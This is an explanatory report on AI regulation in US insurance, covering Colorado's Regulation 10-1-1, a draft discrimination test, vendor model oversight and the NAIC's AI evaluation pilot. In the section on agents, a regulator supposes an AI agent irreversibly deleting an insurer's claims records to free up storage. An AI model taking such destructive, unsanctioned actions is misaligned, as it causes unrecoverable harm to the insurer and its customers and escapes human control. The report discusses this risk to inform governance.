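SB21-169 required the insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance. According to Morelli in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, ACLI found the first draft for life insurers "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable. The final version, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect in November 2023. An amendment extended it to insurers of private cars and to health benefit plans from October 15, 2025.

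Much of the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) resembles the NAIC bulletin, including the list of models, the checks for drift and the oversight of vendors, but the regulation is binding. Every year the insurer must submit a report of no more than ten pages in which an officer attests that the company complies. If it doesn't comply, it must file a plan to correct the failures. The Division can seek civil penalties or suspend a license. Insurers must also give customers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. When a health insurer uses external data or a model built on it to help refuse or change a request for treatment, a medical provider acting for the insurer must take ultimate responsibility.

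The regulation requires a cross-functional governance group, with members from areas such as legal, actuarial and data science. It does not require the group to approve each model. An insurer could have the group set policy, the role that Monitaur called useful in its letter, and leave validation to a separate team.

The Colorado rule is narrower than the bulletin in other ways. It applies only to insurers that use external consumer data, and the framework it requires covers only racial discrimination, although the statute lists many traits. A generalized linear model that prices car insurance from the driver's age, the vehicle and the insurer's own claims records falls under the bulletin but probably outside the Colorado rule. If the insurer adds a credit score, the Colorado rule applies.

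### The 2023 draft test

Regulation 10-1-1 leaves the method for detecting discrimination to a separate rule. In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft of such a rule for life insurance underwriting, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. The law does not require insurers to ask about race, so under the draft they would estimate it from each applicant's name and location. They would use a statistical method that Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) traces to the RAND Corporation.

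The insurer would then use a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare other groups' approval rates with those of White applicants. It could adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. It could stop there if the gap was under five percentage points or if the p-value was 0.05 or more. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups' true approval rates were equal.

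Take an invented insurer with 10,000 applications, and suppose that allowing for age and the other factors leaves the gaps unchanged.

| Estimated group | Applications | Approved | Gap | p-value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 88% | – | – | – |
| Black | 1,500 | 81% | 7 points | Below 0.001 | Test the variables |
| Hispanic | 1,800 | 85% | 3 points | Below 0.001 | Stop |
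| Asian Pacific Islander | 700 | 87% | 1 point | 0.44 | Stop |

Chance doesn't explain the gap for Hispanic applicants well, but the insurer could leave it alone because it is below five points. A small insurer might not have to act on a much larger gap. If it approved 440 of 500 White applicants and 40 of 50 Black applicants, the gap would be eight points, but the p-value would be about 0.11, so the testing would stop.

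The larger insurer would have to find out which external data contributed to the seven-point gap. It would fit two models of its approval decisions, one with all its underwriting variables and another that adds estimated race. It would then compare the coefficients, which measure how strongly each variable affects approval. Suppose the coefficient for a credit-based score falls from 0.40 to 0.31 when race is added. This means some of the score's apparent effect came from its link with race. The draft would treat the score, and the model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to start fixing the problem immediately.

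A parallel test applies to the price per $1,000 of coverage. It leads to the same search if a group's rate differs significantly from that of White customers and is at least 5% above the average for all policies. If the average were $2.00, the group's rate would have to be at least $2.10.

The comparison of coefficients is seriously flawed because the draft sets no minimum change, so a move from 0.400 to 0.399 would count. Coefficients in a logistic regression usually shift a little when somebody adds a variable, even one unrelated to the others, so almost any external data could fail. The test also uses no data on deaths or claims. Under the statute, a negative outcome is unfair only if it exceeds what factors such as losses justify, yet data that accurately predicts early death could fail the draft test because it correlates with race.

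The test would also not apply to some models. The Colorado Division of Insurance classed prescription history as a traditional underwriting factor. If the life insurer in the earlier heart drug case used no data that the draft counts as external, it would not have to run the test, even if it refused Black applicants at a much higher rate than others.

### A law still without its test

The Division has not adopted the draft. ACLI presented its own version in June 2024, and the testing standards were still under consideration in September 2025, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger et al., 2025).

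Life insurers asked how to describe tests that the Division had not yet specified, and the Division waived that part of their 2024 report. In October 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to that year's report and told life insurers to expect to include the description afterwards. The Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first compliance reports from car and health insurers were due. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers all three types of insurer until the Division adopts testing rules. Five years after SB21-169, these insurers have to maintain and report on their governance, but they still have no official test. In practice, their obligations are closer to those of insurers under the NAIC bulletin than the statute suggests.

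There is little public record of Habayeb's views on Colorado. In the webinar that AAIS summarized, he said that differences among states complicate compliance, and advised insurers to build one consistent, repeatable structure and start with their riskiest uses. The summary lists Colorado among the states with their own policies, but does not include his opinion of its definition of unfair discrimination or its draft test.

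Habayeb praised the bulletin for letting insurers choose their own tests, whereas the draft requires them all to use the same one. A single method can suit some models badly, as the comparison of coefficients shows. But an insurer that chooses its own limit could set it at ten points and pass despite the seven-point gap in the example. Regulators could instead require every life insurer to report approval rates by estimated race in the same format, and let each choose further tests to find the cause of a gap. They would still have to decide how large a gap an insurer must explain.

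## Vendor models, generative AI and the 2026 examination pilot

Habayeb thinks insurers should govern the AI they buy the same way as the AI they build. In his 2025 conference interview, published by Monitaur, he advised insurers to use one corporate policy for both, rate both as high, medium or low risk, and have vendors demonstrate their governance under the same program that internal teams follow. He gave Edwards a legal reason in Monitaur's *What insurers need to know about AI governance*: regulators hold insurers responsible for both kinds of AI.

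It makes sense for an insurer to apply the same governance policy and risk rating to vendor models as to its own, because a customer who is refused coverage is no better off when an outside company wrote the model. Getting the same proof from a vendor is harder, since the insurer can only ask to see files that it could order its own data scientists to open.

### The forecast about vendors

Habayeb supports this advice with a forecast that he has worded in two ways. In the interview, he said the share of "embedded AI" in the systems insurers buy would be 85 to 90 percent by the end of 2026. Monitaur's December 2025 newsletter quoted him as saying that "some data" showed about 85 to 90 percent of vendors would have AI in their products by 2027.

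The percentages measure different things, though the dates may be equivalent. Suppose an insurer buys 100 products from 20 vendors, and 18 of those vendors each add AI to only one product. Then 90% of its vendors have AI in their products, but only 18% of the products contain AI. Neither page identifies the data behind its figure, and the original source cannot be traced.

The forecast is plausible, but it doesn't measure risk, because a calendar program that drafts meeting notes counts as much as a model that rejects claims. Habayeb's advice doesn't depend on the figure, since an insurer that buys even one underwriting model needs to know how that model behaves.

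### Getting proof from a vendor

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency that specializes in insurers, discussed the difficulty with state regulators in August 2026. According to the minutes, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he said that some controls depend on contract terms that can be much harder to obtain, such as the right to test a model and to be told about important updates. A vendor can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. Imsirovic also asked how hard it would be to replace a tool once an important process relies on it.

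A vendor may have good reason to refuse to share its training data and code, which may be trade secrets. A large insurer can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a small one that pays $40,000 a year may have to accept the standard contract. Updates also make reperformance, which Monitaur recommends, harder. If a vendor hosts the model and deletes the old version, the insurer cannot rerun decisions made with that version.

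In the webinar summarized by AAIS, Habayeb gave smaller insurers sound but vague advice to manage their relationships with vendors. His general advice on compliance was more useful. He said insurers should know that AI is in use, prove that they evaluated whether it was appropriate, and monitor it. An insurer can do some of this without seeing inside the model.

Suppose a small home insurer buys a model that estimates the cost of roof repairs from aerial photos. Every month, the insurer runs the model on the same 200 settled claims with known costs. In May the estimates average 2% below the true cost, and in June they average 11% below. If the average repair costs $9,000, the typical shortfall has grown from $180 to $990. The insurer knows that something has changed, even if the vendor never announced an update. It can send roof claims to human adjusters while it waits for an explanation.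 The test works only if the vendor allows it and has not trained the model on those 200 claims.

Regulators are also considering whether to supervise vendors directly. Their draft framework covers companies that supply data and models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance, such as home and car cover. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the proposed vendor registry as less than a licensing system. The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) summarize the objections in 11 comment letters. Critics said, for example, that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control and that states might not keep vendors' filings confidential. They also wanted an objective definition of a "material change" to a model.

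The NAIC's *EXPOSURE DOCUMENT INDEX* shows that regulators released a revised draft on November 16, 2026, with comments due by December 30. Even if they adopt it, the framework will not cover the roof model, which estimates claims, or any model sold to life insurers for underwriting. Those insurers would still have to get their own proof.

### Generative AI and the people who build with it

Habayeb judges generative AI, like any other system, by its effect on people. In Monitaur's *NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot*, a first-person guide from early 2026, he warns insurers that their list of AI systems must include more than generative tools. An insurer that lists its chatbots but omits its pricing formulas has probably missed the models that affect customers most.

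He thinks generative AI has changed who wants to build models. In the AAIS webinar he described "non-technical people, non-actuaries, and business leaders" who now wanted to build one for their own tasks. He also told Edwards that governance could help the "junior people deploying high stakes applications" understand what good work looks like. A claims manager can now write instructions for a language model in an afternoon and use it to sort files by urgency. The governance team will not list or test this tool unless the manager knows to tell them about it.

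Imsirovic agreed that the type of AI does not determine the stakes. He would look at the importance of the decision, how much the system can do alone, whether the insurer can explain the system's results, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on a vendor. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps toward a goal and can use other software, may need fairly light governance if it only makes minor, narrowly defined changes to policies, but it needs far more if it pays claims.

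But he also said that a single approach to governance is not enough, because each type of system fails differently. A predictive model may drift, while a generative one may confidently state something false or behave differently after a vendor updates it. An insurer using an agent has to know what the agent can access, who can stop it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. This is compatible with Habayeb's advice if insurers use one policy and one way of rating risk, then choose tests to suit each system.

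### Monitaur on agents

Habayeb's guide to the pilot does not discuss AI agents. Monitaur covered them in *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), an unsigned article that largely retells Imsirovic's presentation. The article repeats figures he attributed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had reviewed more than 177,000 tools built for agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of use to 65%. The number of servers that could make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

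Monitaur advised readers to verify these figures but left out Imsirovic's remark that insurers' own agents were mostly in early pilots. It concluded that an insurer's inventory should cover the model, the tools it can call and the actions it can take. This is sensible because a language model that drafts a payment letter becomes much riskier once somebody connects it to the bank account, even though the model has not changed.

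Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, described a worse possible failure at the same meeting. He said a chatbot that misleads a customer is a problem, but a person can step in and correct the answer, whereas an insurer might never recover if an agent irreversibly deleted its claims records to free up storage.

### The four exhibits

State regulators began testing a common set of questions about insurers' AI in March 2026. They first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Habayeb points out in his guide that it is a questionnaire, not software. The pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They chose insurers partly for their market share, lines of business and expected reliance on AI, according to Alston & Bird.

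Some states used the questions in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned. Market conduct exams cover how an insurer treats its customers, and financial exams cover whether it can pay its claims. Other states sent the supplement as a separate questionnaire. *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner on Mondaq, treats a pilot request as an early inquiry that could affect the scope of a later examination.

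Version 5.0 of the supplement, which the NAIC (2026) published at the end of August, has four exhibits. In Exhibit A, insurers count their AI systems in 13 areas of the business, from marketing to reinsurance, with separate counts for models that directly affect consumers and those with a material financial impact. Regulators can also request a list of models with the insurer's risk rating for each. Exhibit B covers the governance program, including the board's role and vendor oversight. Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, with questions about their limitations, testing and past regulatory action. In Exhibit D, insurers give the source and use of each of 24 named types of data, such as criminal convictions, voice analysis and driving behavior.

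An examiner investigating complaints about the home insurer's roof claims could start with Exhibit A and find four claims models. The inventory shows that one is a vendor model the insurer rates high risk. The examiner then requests Exhibit C for that model and learns from the insurer's monthly tests that the model's estimates fell well below the true costs in June. Exhibit D shows that the model relies on aerial images, weather and location. The examiner can then focus on roof claims settled since the May test, without requesting the same detail about the insurer's marketing software.

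Habayeb warns insurers that a model can be high-risk even if it doesn't affect consumers directly. For example, if a model underestimates $400 million of future claims by 5%, the insurer sets aside $20 million too little, even though no customer has received a wrong decision.

### A policy and proof that people follow it

In the 2025 interview, Habayeb said that regulators preparing for financial exams would want a "package of proof" about how a company handles AI. According to Monitaur's unsigned article, such a package might include dated approvals, test results that match deployment dates, and records of changes. The article warns that experienced examiners can tell such records from documents a company assembles just before an exam.

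Imsirovic similarly said that two companies can have the same policy but govern AI very differently, and that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence. He wanted companies to show an example of a person challenging or stopping a model's output. But when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop, and he had not seen much documentation of their procedures.

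The exhibits only partly close this gap. In the Exhibit B checklist, regulators ask for the document and page number where a policy appears, which proves that somebody wrote it. Exhibit C provides better evidence because the insurer must describe how it tests a model and when it last did so. Regulators don't explicitly ask in either exhibit for a case in which a person overruled the system.

An examiner could still ask an insurer to test whether its adjusters review a model's recommendations before approving them. If the adjusters have accepted all 4,000 recommendations, the model may be excellent, or they may be approving them unread. The insurer could find out by planting 20 obviously wrong recommendations and counting how many the adjusters catch.

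### Habayeb's doubts and the industry's objections

Habayeb mostly welcomes the supplement. He thinks a common pattern of questions would be "a huge win for the industry" because the lack of a shared language for AI governance confuses people. He also considers most of the supplement's contents good business practice. His company benefits from such a standard, and his guide ends by offering software that maps to it, but he still criticizes parts of the supplement.

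His main concern is Exhibit D. He expects insurers to struggle with the detail it requires on the origin and quality of data, and he sees a "slippery slope" from examining AI to examining data management in general. Insurers and regulators could both do a lot of work without learning much. He also says it is still unclear how regulators might evaluate vendors. He adds that states can adapt the questions, so compliance may differ slightly between states.

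ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, went further in a July 2026 letter that the NAIC published. It asked regulators to drop Exhibit D or at least limit it to high-risk systems. It also asked them to exclude generalized linear models and other predictive models with transparent structures, partly because regulators already oversee them. The table compares its main requests with the version that regulators released about six weeks later.

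| ACLI's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Exclude generalized linear models | Included, but counted separately; regulators may stop after Exhibit A |
| Drop Exhibit D or limit it to high-risk systems | Kept and simplified, with no such limit |
| Let insurers send the same answers to several states | Regulators may accept earlier answers that are still current |
| State the confidentiality protections | Answers confidential under the requesting state's law |
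| Remove legal and compliance work, and services for agents and brokers, from Exhibit A | Neither appears in the list |
| Limit "other" operations to those affecting consumers or finances | Adopted almost word for word |
| Label the questions for each type of exam | No labels; regulators adapt the exhibits and follow existing handbooks |

Regulators were right to keep generalized linear models in the questionnaire. ACLI cited an EIOPA analysis that found the risks of these models arise mainly from governance and business practices, not from model structure. That supports including them, because the questionnaire is largely about governance. Keeping them also fits Habayeb's principle, since a higher premium costs a customer the same whether it comes from a linear formula or a neural network.

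ACLI's fallback proposal for Exhibit D is more persuasive. Examiners have good reason to know that a pricing model uses crime statistics or local demographics, which may stand in for race, but they rarely need such detail about a model that routes phone calls. But insurers set their own criteria for high risk, so an insurer could avoid the exhibit by rating a model as moderate, unless an examiner noticed the rating in the inventory and challenged it.

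### Version 5.0 and the vote

Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September that regulators were broadening the pilot's scope. Version 5.0 adds guidance on machine learning, with generalized linear models as an example. But ACLI had complained in July that the previous definition of an AI system could already cover pricing formulas, so the new text may have clarified the scope more than widened it.

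Regulators also defined "agentic AI" and "direct consumer impact", and made the request for a model inventory explicit. They added a question about how insurers govern, monitor and test vendors' systems, which supports Habayeb's view that insurers must still check the models they buy.

Two of the changes could leave examiners with less useful answers. Exhibit A puts generative and agentic models in the same column, so examiners can't tell from the count alone whether a model is an agent that pays claims or a chatbot that answers common questions. In Exhibit D, regulators removed a column that linked each type of data to particular models, so insurers now list the models once at the top. This saves work, but if an insurer lists ten models and says it uses crime statistics, the examiner may have to ask which of the ten use them.

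The working group planned to revise the supplement twice more and consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall national meeting in November. The NAIC index includes entries from early December but lists no vote, so the outcome remains unconfirmed.

The exhibits are optional for regulators, who can shorten them or stop after Exhibit A if an insurer makes little use of AI. Adoption would give every state a finished template but would not require any state to use it. Monitaur's unsigned article therefore went too far in predicting a "nationwide rollout" in November and in saying that small insurers would face the same requirements as national ones.

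States can also continue their own inquiries. In November California, one of the pilot states, asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).
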